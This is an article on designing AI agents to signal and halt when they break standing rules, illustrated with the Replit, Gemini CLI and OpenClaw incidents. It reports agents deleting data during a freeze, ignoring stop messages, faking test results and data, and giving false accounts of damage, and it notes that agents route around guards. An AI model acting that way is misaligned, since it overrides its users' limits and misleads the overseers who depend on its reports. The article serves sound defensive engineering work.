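# Making AI Agents Fail Loudly When They Break a Rule

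## What it means for an agent to fail loudly

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by calling tools in a loop, reading each result before choosing the next action. Companies now let agents delete files, change bookings and move money, and leave them running for hours without supervision. They also give agents standing rules, which are instructions that should hold for the whole deployment, such as "ask before deleting". An agent fails loudly if breaking a rule produces a signal that a person or program will receive and must act on. It fails silently if it breaks a rule while every visible signal indicates normal operation.

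The difference matters most for irreversible actions, meaning those that nobody can reasonably undo. *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, a report from the non-profit coalition Partnership on AI, includes financial transfers, deleted data and sent messages among them. It recommends automated monitoring that flags an anomaly while the agent is still working, then either halts the agent or calls in a person. Much of the vocabulary for describing silent failure comes from software engineers, who dealt with it long before language models existed.

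### The agent loop, and where to keep a rule

A language model by itself only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, turns it into an agent. At each step the harness assembles the context from the instructions, the conversation so far and the results of earlier actions, and the model reads all of it afresh. The model answers either with a message for the user or with a tool call, a short structured text that names a tool and supplies its arguments. If it makes a tool call, the harness runs the tool, adds the result to the context and calls the model again.

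Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, follows this pattern, according to InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026). In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the request "fix the bug in the auth module" might lead the agent to read several files, run the tests, edit the code, run the tests again, correct a style error and test once more before producing a final version. The model reasons at each step, while the harness executes the commands, collects the outputs, manages permissions and controls when the loop ends.

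A single request can therefore set off many actions that the user never checks individually. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in one turn, and that the accumulated text could exhaust the context window, the maximum amount a model can handle at once. Some of that text then has to be dropped, so an instruction the user typed at the start may not be in the text the model reads at step three hundred unless the harness puts it there.

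The easiest place to put a standing rule is the prompt, the written instructions in the context. But a rule there depends on the model to follow it. If the model generates a call that breaks the rule, no other component has the rule to check the call against. The harness can hold the rule as code that inspects each tool call before running it. It can also make the call wait until a program or a person allows it, which engineers call a halt gate. A tool can hold the rule in its own code, which binds every caller of that tool but not an agent that reaches the same service another way, such as through a command line.

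Rules can also be enforced through credentials, the keys and tokens that a tool presents to an outside service. If a key permits reading but not deleting, every deletion attempted with that key fails, whichever tool attempts it. Finally, rules can be built into the resource itself. A payment account can have a spending limit, and a storage service can keep deleted data for a week, regardless of who makes the request.

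Enforcing a rule in code outside the model closes off some ways around it, but that code has less context. A payment account can check an amount against a limit, for example, but it has no record of a manager agreeing to an exception over the phone. Most rules also start out as English sentences and have to be translated, and a rule like "Be reasonable about refunds" is harder to put into code than "No refunds above $100". *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies of safety enforcement for agents, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning.

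### Preconditions, contracts and modules that stop

The practice of writing down what must be true before and after a piece of code runs owes much to a paper of 1969. In it Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced the notation P{Q}R, which means that if the assertion P is true before program Q starts, the assertion R will be true when Q finishes. P is the precondition, and programmers now call R the postcondition. Hoare's worked example divides x by y through repeated subtraction, leaving a quotient q and a remainder r. It has no precondition, and its postcondition is:

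x = r + y × q, and r < y

The notation covers only programs that finish. This program runs forever when y = 0, so even a correct proof of the postcondition does not protect against that input.

Hoare wanted assertions for mathematical proof. Forty years later, in *Retrospective* (2009), he recalled his surprise that Microsoft's developers used them to catch mistakes. The developers ran the assertions in overnight tests, so that an error showed up as close as possible to where it occurred, and removed the assertions that took more computation before delivery. Anyone deploying an agent should hesitate to remove such checks, because the unusual request that leads the agent to break a rule may well arrive for the first time in production.

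Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, compared preconditions and postconditions to the terms of a business contract. A client in Paris gives a courier a package of no more than 5 kg and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it within four hours, but need not deal with packages that are heavier or unpaid. If a call violates the precondition, the bug is in the caller, and if the result violates the postcondition, the bug is in the routine that produced it. Meyer also added the class invariant, a condition that every object of a given kind must satisfy whenever outside code can observe it. In a binary tree, for instance, each child must record the correct node as its parent. An invariant check is ordinary code that tests whether such a condition still holds.

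When a programmer turns on monitoring in Eiffel, Meyer's language, a violated assertion raises an exception, which interrupts normal execution. C++ now has similar features, and ACCU's *On Contracts and Safety* gives an example where the precondition is the business rule that a user's new name must not be empty. A standing rule for an agent can also be written as a precondition.

Gray (1985), in *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, had already applied a similar discipline to whole running processes. Gray worked at Tandem Computers, which sold machines designed to keep running when parts broke. Gray's fail-fast module either functions correctly or detects the fault, signals failure and stops. It routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results, outputs and data structures. Since a stopped module cannot report that it has stopped, Gray's designs also have modules send an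 "I AM ALIVE" message at intervals or reset a watchdog timer. Engineers now call such a signal a heartbeat and treat its absence as a failure.

Gray's way to keep a system useful when its modules stop at every fault was to have a spare ready. He examined the error logs of the spooler, a Tandem program built from fail-fast processes, on several dozen systems. When one process stopped, its twin retried the operation, and only one of 132 software faults stopped the twin as well. The rest were transient, caused by a temporary combination of circumstances. Retrying may not work when an agent breaks a rule, because if the rule has dropped out of the context, it will still be missing on the second attempt.

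Gray and Meyer disagree about how many checks to write. Meyer rejects the "defensive" style, in which caller and routine both test the same condition, because redundant checks add complexity and so create more places for things to go wrong. His rule is that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the body of the routine, never in both. That works when the caller is code whose author has read the contract and can guarantee the condition. A language model may break the rule however clearly the prompt states it, so Gray's habit of checking everything looks better for tools with irreversible effects.

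The case for stopping early is that a wrong value can spread if nothing stops it. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avizienis et al., 2004) gives the standard account of how this happens. A fault, such as a coding mistake, produces an error, which is an incorrect part of the system's state. The error becomes a failure when it reaches the service that others use. If component A passes a wrong result to component B, A's failure becomes a fault for B, and the chain starts again. An undetected error is called latent, and it can stay in a database for months.

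Whoever finally notices has to work back along that chain, often after the intermediate states are gone. Shore's *Fail Fast*, a column in the magazine *IEEE Software*, similarly complains that programs that automatically work around errors fail later, in mysterious ways. It advises making software fail "immediately and visibly". Hoare observed in 1969 that removing an error after a program has gone into use often costs more than removing it in testing, and that for some programs the cost of an error is almost incalculable, with a lost spacecraft as his first example.

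### A $140 refund, twice

Suppose a shop's customer-service agent may refund up to $100 per order and must ask a manager about anything larger. A customer returns a pair of headphones and asks for a $140 refund.

In the first design, the limit is a sentence in the prompt. The conversation runs long, the customer insists, and the model generates a call to the refund tool with the amount 140. The harness confirms that the call has an order number and a positive amount, and runs it. The payment service has no limit of its own and returns "succeeded". The model then sends the customer a message that the money is on its way.

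The log now contains one more successful refund. The amount goes into the day's accounts, the monthly report and the customer's bank balance, and it never looks different from a refund that the rules allowed. An accountant might compare refunds with the limit at the end of the month, but by then the agent may have done the same thing four hundred times, and the shop must either absorb the loss or ask customers for their money back. Avizienis and his co-authors would call this an unsignaled failure.

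In the second design the limit is a precondition inside the refund tool:

```
def refund(order, amount):
    over_limit = order.refunded + amount > 100
    if over_limit and not manager_approved(order, amount):
        pause_agent_and_alert_manager(order, amount)
        raise RuleBroken("refund limit")
    payments.refund(order, amount)
```

The model generates the same call. The shop has refunded nothing on this order yet, so the sum is 0 + 140, which exceeds 100, and no manager has approved it. The program pauses the agent, sends the manager the order number and the amount, and raises an exception. The last line never runs, so no money moves. The manager needs a few minutes to repair the breach, and the customer has a short wait.

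The alert matters because, if the tool only raised the exception, an ordinary harness would return the error text to the model as another tool result, and only the component that had just broken the rule would receive the signal. The model might then pass the case to a manager or look for another way to satisfy the customer. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents handling customer transactions in which a guard blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is a single study, and the reviewers rate the certainty of such evidence as very low, but an agent that cannot refund $140 could similarly try two refunds of $70. The check therefore adds each new refund to the amount already refunded on the order.

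Even that sum can go wrong if two copies of the agent handle the same order at once. Each reads that the shop has refunded nothing so far, passes the check with $70, and pays. Meyer noted this problem in 1992. When several processors share a queue, one client can find room in it, and another can fill it before the first acts. The usual remedy is to put the check and the payment in one transaction, a group of operations that the system carries out entirely or not at all. An invariant check could also compare the shop's ledger with its approvals every few minutes. It would find an excess refund made by any route, but only after the money had left.

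The code handles the manager's approval separately, following Meyer's rule that an assertion should never describe a special but expected case. A customer who is owed $140 is an expected case, and the agent should ask for approval in the normal way, but a call for $140 without approval is a bug. If the shop sent the same alarm for both, the manager would soon stop reading the alarms. Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm the people it should inform.

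The designer also has to decide what happens when the guard itself breaks. In the code above, an error while looking up the approval or sending the alert also ends the function before the payment, so a broken guard blocks the refund. Engineers call this design fail-closed. A fail-open guard would let the refund through when it could not complete its check. People disagree about which design is right when blocking an action would itself cause harm.

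### Ariane 5: a loud failure that was not safe

On 4 June 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded about 40 seconds into its flight. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to software that detected an error but responded to it in the wrong way.

Two identical inertial reference units measured Ariane 5's position and movement, one active and the other on standby. Both ran software from the earlier Ariane 4, including an alignment routine that served no purpose after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. The routine converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity much faster than Ariane 4, so the value did not fit and the processor raised an exception.

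The engineers had foreseen this kind of error. They had found seven variables at risk and protected four. They left the other three, including this one, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload under 80 per cent and believed that these values were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That belief was wrong for Ariane 5, whose trajectory the project partners had agreed to leave out of the unit's specification.

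The specification required a unit to respond to any exception by reporting the failure on the data bus, storing the details in memory and shutting down its processor. The standby unit did so first. The active unit shut down for the same reason within one data cycle, 72 milliseconds, so the main computer had no working unit to switch to. It treated a diagnostic pattern from the failed active unit as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position. The rocket turned until it was flying at an angle of more than 20 degrees to the airflow, the boosters tore away, and the self-destruct system fired.

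Each unit had failed fast by Gray's definition: it detected a fault, signalled and stopped. But the Board concluded that the decision to stop the processor was what "finally proved fatal". A unit cannot restart in flight because its attitude is too difficult to recalculate, and the Board suggested that the computers could have kept supplying their best estimates instead. The designers had been thinking of random hardware failures, and a spare is a sensible protection against those. However, a spare with the same software has the same bug, a limitation Gray had described eleven years earlier in processes that run in lockstep. Having a second copy of the same model review an agent's actions from the same context carries a comparable risk.

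Engineers disagreed about whether an assertion would have saved the rocket. Jézéquel and Meyer (1997), in *Put it in the contract*, pointed out that the 16-bit requirement appeared in an obscure part of a document and nowhere in the code. They thought the team would probably have avoided the crash with an explicit precondition. Eachus (1997), in *Re: Papers on the Ariane-5 crash and Design by Contract*, a reply in an online discussion group, objected that the assertion did exist, and that its prescribed response treated out-of-range data as a sign of broken hardware. The Board's findings support Eachus on what happened in flight, because the software detected the exception but handled it badly, and one more check with the same response would have changed nothing. Jézéquel and Meyer have the stronger case about the years before the flight, when a visible precondition might have led somebody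 to compare it with the new trajectory.

So designers have to decide separately who is told about a failure and what state the failure leaves behind. Avizienis et al. define a fail-safe system as one whose failures are all minor to an acceptable extent, with harm no larger than the ordinary benefit of the service. Stopping is fail-safe for the refund agent because the worst result is that a customer waits. Stopping is less clearly fail-safe for an agent halfway through moving a database between two servers, because a sudden halt can leave both copies incomplete unless the system can undo the unfinished work.

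The term "fail-silent" can cause confusion here, because dependability engineers use it for a component that stops producing any output when it fails. That is often desirable, because other components can detect the missing heartbeat and take over, whereas plausible but wrong output may mislead them. The main computer on Ariane 5 might have performed better if it had received no data instead of a diagnostic pattern, which it interpreted as flight data. An agent that breaks a rule while reporting success fails silently in nearly the opposite sense, because its output continues and looks normal.

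### Five questions to ask of a breach

Incidents with agents differ a good deal in their details, and the same five questions make them easier to compare.

1. Where was the rule kept? It may have been in the prompt, the harness, the tool, the credentials or the resource, or only in a document, as with Ariane's 16-bit limit.
2. What signal did the breach produce? An entry in a log that reads the same as a permitted action does not count as one.
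3. Who received the signal? The answer should be a person or program that could recognise it and had the power to act. Ariane's main computer received a signal and misread it.
4. What stopped the agent? A gate may have blocked the action, or a person may have intervened. Sometimes the agent simply finished the task.
5. How long did that take? The useful comparison is with the moment at which the harm became permanent. The refund check acts before any money moves, while on Ariane 5 a little over two seconds separated the shutdown of the guidance units from the break-up of the rocket, too short a time for anyone on the ground to help.

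## Replit and Gemini CLI: agents whose own reports were wrong

In July 2025, two people trying out coding agents each came to believe, from the agent's own account, that it had destroyed their data for good. Important parts of both accounts were false. An agent from Replit, a company whose service builds and hosts software from plain-English instructions, deleted a live database and then wrongly reported that nobody could restore it. A few days later, Gemini CLI, a Google agent that works through the command line, reported that it had lost a user's files, which he eventually found on his own disk.

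### The code freeze at Replit

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people who build software businesses. He had been using Replit's agent for nine days to make an app for browsing a database of business contacts, according to a Fast Company report quoted in the Spanish blog post *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. Replit wrote the code, ran the app and stored the database.

Lemkin's posts showed warning signs before the deletion, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs galore* (2025). On 17 July he called Replit the most addictive app he had ever used. The next day he complained that the agent had been covering up bugs with fake data and fake reports, and had misreported a unit test (an automatic test of one small piece of code). Gizmodo's *Replit’s AI Agent Wipes Company’s Codebase During Vibecoding Session*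 adds that the agent had built a parallel, fake algorithm that made the app appear to work. In a video, Lemkin also described a table of 4,000 people who did not exist, and said he had told the agent eleven times, in capital letters, not to do this.

Lemkin had also declared a freeze by instructing the agent to change nothing without his explicit permission. When he came back to the project, the records were gone.

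Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database* (2025) attributes the loss to a database push command. Such a command changes a database's structure to match a description in the code. Prisma, whose tool includes one, explains that these commands are meant for development, where the data is usually disposable, but that an agent can easily mistake them for a way to update a live database. The company traces most of the data loss that agents cause to a handful of such commands. It also acknowledges that older versions of its tool suggested a complete reset whenever they could not handle a database's state, so an agent could wipe a database by following the tool's suggestion.

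Lemkin asked the agent what had happened. Its replies confirmed the deletion, listed the instructions it had broken and, at his request, rated the damage at 95 out of 100. According to those replies, a rollback to an earlier saved version was impossible because every version of the database was gone. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and on 19 July he posted that it had worked. The next day he tried to impose another freeze, and by his account the agent broke it almost immediately.

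The rule against changes was therefore only in the prompt. Nothing stopped the agent before it finished deleting the records, and no alarm reached Lemkin, who discovered the breach when he returned to the project. It is unclear how long the records had been missing, because in his first post about it he mentions only the time since his last session.

### Whose word the story rests on

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, the one behind the live app. He called this unacceptable and said it should never be possible. As The Stack reports, he also confirmed that the company had backups, and he acknowledged users' complaints about code freezes.

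The evidence for the fake data, the false test reports and the second broken freeze is Lemkin's own account. He posted screenshots, but The Stack notes that he did not publish his exact prompts or the whole sequence of events, so outsiders cannot check how he worded the freeze. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for an app that one man built so quickly. That is a reasonable doubt about how much harm the deletion did, but it matters less to how the deletion happened, since an agent with the same access to a busier database could have run the same command.

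Other details come from the agent. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* shows that the figures of 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies appeared in one of the agent's messages. News reports repeated them in rounded form. A count from the restored database would be better evidence. The agent also described the loss as months of work, although Lemkin had been using it for nine days. The explanation that it had "panicked instead of thinking" comes only from the agent.

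There is little reason to trust that explanation. When a user asks an agent why it did something, the model generates a plausible reply from the text of the session. It can summarise the commands correctly because the text includes them and their results, but the text contains no record of a motive. Panic is what a person might plead after a similar mistake. Lemkin also supplied much of the answer himself when he asked whether the agent had deleted the entire database without permission during a freeze.

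Programmers disagree about whether it is worth asking an agent to explain what it did. In a Hacker News discussion of the Gemini incident, copied on the site frontpage, one commenter argued that a model will make up something that sounds right but has no connection with what it did. Another replied that a model can read a very long session much faster than a person, and may spot a command that failed or an output that the harness cut short. Using a model to search the session this way seems sound as long as somebody then checks the log. That person can find out which command removed the table, but probably not why the agent ran it.

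The claim about the rollback was easier to test. According to The Stack, Replit's quick-start guide already described rollback as covering database changes. Hackaday still reported the agent's version as fact, writing that Replit had no rollback features and that everything was lost. Lemkin later told Fortune that, with what he had since learned, he would have challenged the agent's report instead of relying on it. A user who believes a false report of total loss may delete the project or start rebuilding over data that a rollback would have saved.

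### A freeze the agent cannot break

On 20 July Lemkin concluded that there was no way to enforce a code freeze in apps like Replit. That was true when the freeze was only a sentence in the prompt. To enforce a freeze, the designer has to remove the agent's ability to make changes.

One way is to restrict the agent's database account to read-only access. An attempted deletion then fails with "permission denied", a clear signal that the harness can pass on to a person.

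The freeze can still fail if the agent owns the production tables. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, a table's owner can always drop it, whatever other rights an administrator has revoked. An agent owns any tables it creates under its own account, so the production tables should belong to a different account. The freeze must also cover every other key the agent can reach, including any that would let it delete the data through a cloud provider's interface, as happened in the PocketOS incident discussed later.

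A second way is to give the agent a separate environment. The agent works on a development database with its own address and password, and has no credentials for production. This is more convenient than revoking permissions, because the agent can keep working during a freeze and a mistaken push destroys only test data. But finished changes have to reach production eventually, so much of the risk moves to publishing, which needs its own halt gate. Developers may also struggle to reproduce a fault that appears only with real customer records, and copying those records into development creates a privacy problem.

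The harness can also enforce a freeze by withholding every tool that writes data or runs commands. The model can then discuss the project and propose changes, but cannot make them.

Replit moved towards separate environments and restricted tools. Within days, Masad announced that the company was rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases. He said that staging environments, where developers test a release, were on the way, and that Replit was working on a planning mode in which users could talk to the agent without risking their code. Fortune also lists improvements to rollback. By mid-2026, according to Replit's documentation, the agent could edit the development database but not the production one.

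If the separation works as documented, it would have prevented the deletion however the model interpreted Lemkin's instructions. But it would not have enforced the whole freeze, because an agent with no access to production data can still rewrite the app's code after the user has asked it to stop. Only the planning mode addresses that.

### Gemini CLI and the missing folder

Anuraag Gupta, a product lead at the cybersecurity firm Cyware, was trying out coding agents and called himself a curious product manager, not a developer, according to a report excerpted on Slashdot. He asked Gemini CLI to rename its working folder and move the existing files to a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project". Agents like this one operate on local files with the user's privileges, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) explains, and they decide which files to touch.

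The session went roughly as follows.

1. The agent failed to rename the folder, because it was working inside it, and tried another approach.
2. It ran `mkdir "..\anuraag_xyz project"`, which should create the new folder one level up, on Gupta's desktop. The two dots stand for the parent of the current folder.
3. It ran `move * "..\anuraag_xyz project"`. On Windows this moves files but leaves subfolders behind.
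4. It listed the original folder, found the subfolders still there, and moved them individually.
5. It took the empty original folder as a sign that the job was done.

Gupta could not see the new folder on his desktop. The agent searched for it without success, then generated a long apology. According to the apology, the `mkdir` command had "likely failed silently" and the data was lost.

Gupta wrote in a published account of the incident that the `move` command, given a folder that did not exist, had renamed every file to "anuraag_xyz project", so that each file overwrote the one before and only the last survived. He acknowledged in the same post that he knew almost nothing about how Windows commands work and had written the analysis with the help of AI.

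That analysis was wrong. Commenters in the frontpage thread pointed out that Windows refuses the command in this situation, with the message "Cannot move multiple files to a single file". They also noticed that a chain of overwrites would have left one file called "anuraag_xyz project" on the desktop, and there was none. One guessed that `mkdir` had created the folder somewhere else. Gupta later searched more deeply and found his files in the root of the C: drive. He apologised for the alarm and wrote that the agent's replies and the later "analysis" by Gemini and Claude had sent him down "a bad rabbit hole". The agent had not deleted the files, but it remains unclear why they ended up there.

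The correction spread less widely than the original story. In mid-2026 the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* still repeated Gupta's report that the agent had permanently deleted his files. Vanlightly's *Remediation*, an essay on recovering from agents' mistakes, also treats the deletion as real, but the correction doesn't undermine its main argument. Vanlightly doubts that an agent should attempt a repair when its picture of the system no longer matches the system's actual state, and suggests relying on backups, logs and people outside the agent. Gupta's files were intact when the agent reported them lost, so an attempted repair could have caused the first actual damage.

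In *Agent wiped D: drive instead of deleting one folder*, a 2026 thread on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reported that the agent had automatically run `rmdir /s /q` on the wrong path. This Windows command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. Cursor's staff called the behavior a bug they were tracking and advised users to turn off automatic approval for destructive commands. A check after the command runs can't bring the files back, so the harness has to check the path first.

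### Reading the result back

In Gupta's case, `mkdir` either failed or created the folder in the wrong place, so there was no folder at the expected location on his desktop. A one-line test for the folder immediately after `mkdir` would have halted the agent before it moved any files.

Checking only the command's exit code would be weaker. Programs return this code when they finish, by convention zero for success, and a harness should check it. But `mkdir` also returns zero when it creates a folder somewhere other than where Gupta wanted it.

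After the move, the agent checked the source folder instead of the destination. The source would be empty whether the files had been moved correctly, moved to the wrong place or deleted, so only checking the destination could distinguish these outcomes. The agent later reported that security constraints prevented it from searching outside the project folder. If that was accurate, the harness had let it write to places it could not read. A safer harness would refuse any move whose result the agent cannot inspect.

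A read-back check is ordinary code that queries the system after an action and compares the answer with the intended result. For moving a folder it could look like this:

```
def move_folder(source, target):     # target: full path the user approved
    before = inventory(source)       # path, size and checksum of each file
    create_folder(target)
    check(is_folder(target), "target folder missing")
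    copy_contents(source, target)
    check(inventory(target) == before, "copy does not match")
    delete(source)

def check(condition, problem):
    if not condition:
        pause_agent_and_alert_user(problem)
        raise ReadBackFailed(problem)
```

Suppose the source holds 30 files and the new folder ends up in the wrong place. The first check looks for it at the approved path, finds nothing, pauses the agent and alerts the user. If the folder is in the right place but the disk fills up after 18 files, the second check finds that 12 are missing. In both cases, all 30 originals are still in the source, because the program deletes them only after both checks have passed.

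The target has to be a full path that the user has approved. If the program accepted `..\anuraag_xyz project` and misinterpreted the two dots as `mkdir` did, the check would look in the wrong place, find the folder there and pass. Copying is safer than moving, but it takes longer and temporarily needs twice the disk space. Those drawbacks seem minor when the files exist nowhere else.

The Gemini CLI documentation advises users to verify an edit by reading the file again or, better, by running the project's tests. This is good advice, but users have to remember to follow it, while a check in the harness runs every time. Designers also can't assume that the model will notice a bad result unprompted. A later section covers experiments in which researchers deliberately made tools fail to measure whether models notice.

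The same approach would have settled several of the questions at Replit. The harness could have checked whether a rollback was possible by restoring the latest backup into a new database and counting the rows. It could also have run a unit test itself to see whether it passed, and shown Lemkin the result.

The 4,000 fictional people would have been harder to detect. A program that counted the rows would have found 4,000, and one that checked the format of the names and email addresses might have found no errors. Reading data back confirms that it was stored, but not where it came from. Checking its origin requires comparing it with an independent source, such as the contact list the user originally supplied.

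### Code that runs but hides the error

An agent can also write a program that hides errors whenever it runs. Jamie Twiss reported a test for this in a guest article in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum in January 2026, summarised by hapticpaper (2026) in *AI coding assistants are getting worse*. Twiss gave several versions of ChatGPT a short program that referred to a column missing from its table of data, and asked them to fix the bug. This was impossible because no change to the code could supply the missing data.

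The older models tended to point out the missing column or add defensive checks. Newer models tended towards what Twiss calls silent failure, in which the code runs without an error but gives a subtly wrong result. A model could, for example, fill the missing column with the table's row numbers, and later calculations would use these made-up values. In the terminology of Avizienis et al., this "fix" turns a detected error into a latent one.

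This small test used a single impossible request, so it cannot show how common the behaviour is. The wording may also have mattered, because Twiss asked for code without commentary, which ruled out the most natural way for a model to report the problem. A programmer might also have mistyped the name of an existing column, in which case guessing the intended one could be helpful.

Twiss's broader claim, that coding models stopped improving during 2025 and then began to decline, looks even weaker. Fowler (2026), in *November Inflection*, calls November 2025 an important point in AI-assisted programming, mainly because Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that month, and quotes the programmer Simon Willison on how many harder coding problems then became solvable. However, Fowler does not address the narrower finding that a model can hide a missing column when a user insists on code that runs, and a model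 can still do this after becoming much better at writing programs.

Anyone who deploys a coding agent can test for the problem directly. A test that runs the program on valid data and compares the output with a known answer would probably expose row numbers used in place of prices. A second test can remove a required column and reject the code unless the program stops with an error. The agent should not have permission to edit either test, or it could hide a failure by changing what the test expects.

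## The OpenClaw inbox: a rule lost and a stop command ignored

Lemkin and Gupta both discovered the problem after the agent had finished. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, watched an agent start clearing out her email against her instructions, but she could not stop it from her phone.

The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on its owner's computer (a Mac mini in Yue's case) and takes instructions through chat apps. Its gateway, a program that runs continuously on that computer, receives each message and serves as the harness.

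### From 6:00 to 6:03 pm

Yue had used the agent for weeks on a small test account, which she called her toy inbox, before she pointed it at her real one. In her posts of 23 February, reproduced by Willison (2026), she said she had told the agent to suggest what it would archive or delete, with the instruction "don't action until I tell you to".

Her screenshot shows the agent's commands in the chat between her messages. The model had written a comment above one command calling it the "nuclear option". That command was to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what was going on. At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything" and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on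 it, as she told the agent in a later exchange quoted in The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

The approval rule existed only as a sentence in the conversation, and breaking it triggered no alert. Yue noticed because the commands appeared in a chat she happened to be reading. The agent continued for at least three minutes after her first question, plus the time it took her to reach the computer.

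Sources differ on how much the agent deleted. TechBriefly reports more than 200 emails. The researcher Kate Crawford told an audience in Barcelona that it deleted the entire inbox, according to Ahmed (2026), in *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) mentions only an attempt to delete. In its apology, the agent said "hundreds", but that included archived emails as well as trashed ones, and an agent's account of its own damage is weak evidence, as Replit's case showed. The agent probably didn't delete the entire inbox, because the comments on its commands say they targeted old mail and exempted the keep list. The loss may also have been temporary, since archiving only removes an email from the inbox and Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days.

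### How the rule could disappear

Yue said that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Compaction replaces the older part of an agent's working text with a short summary so that the text fits within the model's limit. According to OpenClaw's *Compaction* (2026), documentation from just before the incident, it was on by default. When a session neared the limit, OpenClaw summarised the older conversation, kept the recent messages intact, and from then on gave the model the summary instead of the original.

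Yue gave her instruction before the agent started reading the emails, so it was in the older part. A summary can keep a task and drop the condition attached to it. The comments in the screenshot fit that pattern, because they mention a keep list and the aim of clearing old mail but not approval. An agent that had lost the whole request would probably have done less harm.

OpenClaw gave no notice that the approval rule had been lost. It reported compaction with the line "Auto-compaction complete", but only in verbose mode. @gguf/claw's *Slash Commands*, a copy of OpenClaw's documentation from that month, advised owners to keep this mode off in normal use. Yue may have had it on, since her chat displayed the agent's commands, which OpenClaw mostly hides otherwise. Even so, she could not have learned from that line that the rule was missing. The next section covers how often compaction loses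 rules and how a harness can check for it.

The compaction diagnosis is Yue's own, and nobody has independently confirmed it. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that another user suggested she had other instructions telling the agent to be proactive. She replied that she had deleted all the ones she could find in its files, but might have missed something and had not figured that part out. The two explanations could both be true, because OpenClaw adds certain files from the owner's workspace to the model's instructions. An overlooked "be proactive" could have stayed in the context after "don't action" was lost.

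The agent's apology does not show whether the rule was lost. Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, and it answered, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." Her question contained the rule, so the model could have given the same answer even if the rule appeared nowhere else in its context. The summary would be better evidence. OpenClaw saves it in the session's history, so anyone with Yue's files could check whether it includes the approval rule. If it does, the model broke a rule that was still in its context, and better summaries would not have helped.

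### Why the messages did not stop the agent

The agent may never have received Yue's commands while it was working, although the OECD incident monitor's entry, *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent*, describes it as ignoring them. When an agent is busy, the gateway can hold a chat message in a queue, and the message has no effect until the gateway adds it to the context and calls the model again. Even then, its effect depends on what the model generates.

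OpenClaw used "collect" mode by default when an agent was busy, according to a copy of its queue documentation kept by the openskynet project. In this mode, the gateway held new messages until the current run ended, then delivered them together. A plain request to stop would therefore not reach the agent until the run was over.

Killing a process works through the operating system instead. On a Mac, the `kill` command sends the process a signal. The ordinary signal is a request to quit, which lets the program clean up first, while the forced version, `kill -9`, ends the process without running any more of its code. Neither signal depends on the model reading anything. However, killing the gateway cannot reverse a deletion. A command that the gateway started may also keep running without it, so Yue was right to kill everything.

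OpenClaw also had a stop command, `/stop`. When the owner typed it in the same chat, the gateway cancelled the run directly, bypassing both the queue and the model. A few ordinary words worked too. OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases*, a code change from the week of the incident, shows that until then the gateway put the message in lower case, trimmed the spaces at either end and looked for an exact match in a list of six words: stop, esc, abort, wait, exit and interrupt.

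By that test, "stop" alone would have ended the run, but "STOP OPENCLAW", "Stop don't do anything" and "Do not do that" would have counted as ordinary chat messages. Yue's version and settings are unknown, but if she was running this code, the words she added to "stop" for clarity or emphasis kept it from working as a command.

One chat box carried both conversation and emergency commands, and only exact wording separated them. A frightened user can't be expected to remember the list of accepted phrases. Programmers who control physical machines face the same problem when commands share a queue. In tl-elliptec's *The stop() command*, the documentation of a motor-control library, the stop command skips the queue because a normal request would wait behind the movement it was meant to interrupt. Even this command cannot halt a movement to a fixed position once it has begun.

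Some OpenClaw commands may have been equally hard to interrupt. According to OpenClaw's *Exec Tool*, by default a command still running after ten seconds moved to the background, where it could continue until it reached a 30-minute limit. OpenClaw's *Chat commands, aborting tasks, and stopping a run* still gives a separate instruction for ending background processes, and the owner has to ask the agent to run it. If "keep looping" referred to a loop inside a single script, that script could have kept trashing emails without returning to the model, perhaps even after a correct `/stop`.

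### Weeks of success on the wrong inbox

Yue called the incident a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the toy inbox had made her overconfident. By her account, the toy inbox was too small to trigger compaction, so those weeks were evidence only that the agent would wait for approval while the instruction was still in its context.

Suppose a model can handle 200,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) at once, and each email adds 500. A toy inbox of 40 emails would take up only 20,000 tokens, so OpenClaw wouldn't need to compact the text. A real inbox of 1,000 emails would take up 500,000, so OpenClaw would have to compact the text before the agent had read them all.

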